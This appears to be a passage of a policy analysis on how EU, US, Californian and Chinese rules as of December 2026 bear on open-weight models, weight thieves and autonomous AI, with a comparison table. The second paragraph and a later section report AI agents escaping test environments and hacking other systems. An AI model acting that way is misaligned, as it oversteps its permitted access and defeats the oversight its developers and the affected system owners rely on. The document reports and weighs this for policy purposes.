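Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The percentage is the larger figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, but the €15 million could be more frightening to a small developer of an open model. Restricting such a model's access to the market would stop European companies from selling services based on it, but criminals who had already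 downloaded the model would still have their copies.

The Commission may first use these powers to investigate AI agents that escaped from test environments. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that agents got out during tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the European rules do not cover the stage when a new model is least understood and often has its safeguards switched off.

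China's proposals could matter more for open weights than any of these. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and offer a simplified licence for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

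Beijing could still refuse the simplified licence for models with strong hacking ability, which could quickly cut off the supply of the best open weights. On Raschka's December figures, losing the Chinese models would roughly double the open-weight lag. The draft gives little sign that Beijing intends to do this. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, although one of its stated aims is to prevent misuse.

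### Whom the rules reach

Laws against hacking and fraud apply to anyone who rents a machine to commit those crimes, however much computing they use. These laws deter people who fear arrest, and they let the police demand a provider's records. Someone who steals a model's weights for a foreign government has less reason to fear arrest, so the most useful law against that kind of theft is one that requires the developer to protect its weights.

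The law has to work through the people and companies around an AI acting on its own, because a court can't fine or imprison the AI itself. A cloud provider can close the AI's account, and a court can hold the developer responsible for what the AI did. CyberScoop reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking in the summer. Such a case is much harder to bring if the AI runs on open weights that someone modified and released anonymously.

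The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Person with open weights | Thief | AI on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule (in force) | No effect on small rentals | Limits large rentals abroad by Chinese and other covered companies, but not a state's own data centres | No effect on small rentals |
| US customer-identification rule (proposed in 2024) | Would identify foreign customers of American providers | The same, unless the thief owns the machines | Would make renting harder without a human helper or a false identity |
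| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer must test and reduce risks before publishing a model above the threshold | Developer must protect the weights | Developer must assess the risk of losing control; research exemption in dispute |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer must publish its safety framework | Framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Developer must report certain serious incidents |
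| US pre-release access and export orders (in use) | Could delay publication, but can't recall a published model | No effect after the theft | Can shut down a hosted model, but not copies elsewhere |
| Three bills in Congress (not law) | Could block publication of a dangerous model | No effect on a model already stolen | SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable |
| China's export controls (draft) | Could delay new Chinese open models | Little effect | Little effect, except through fewer new open models |
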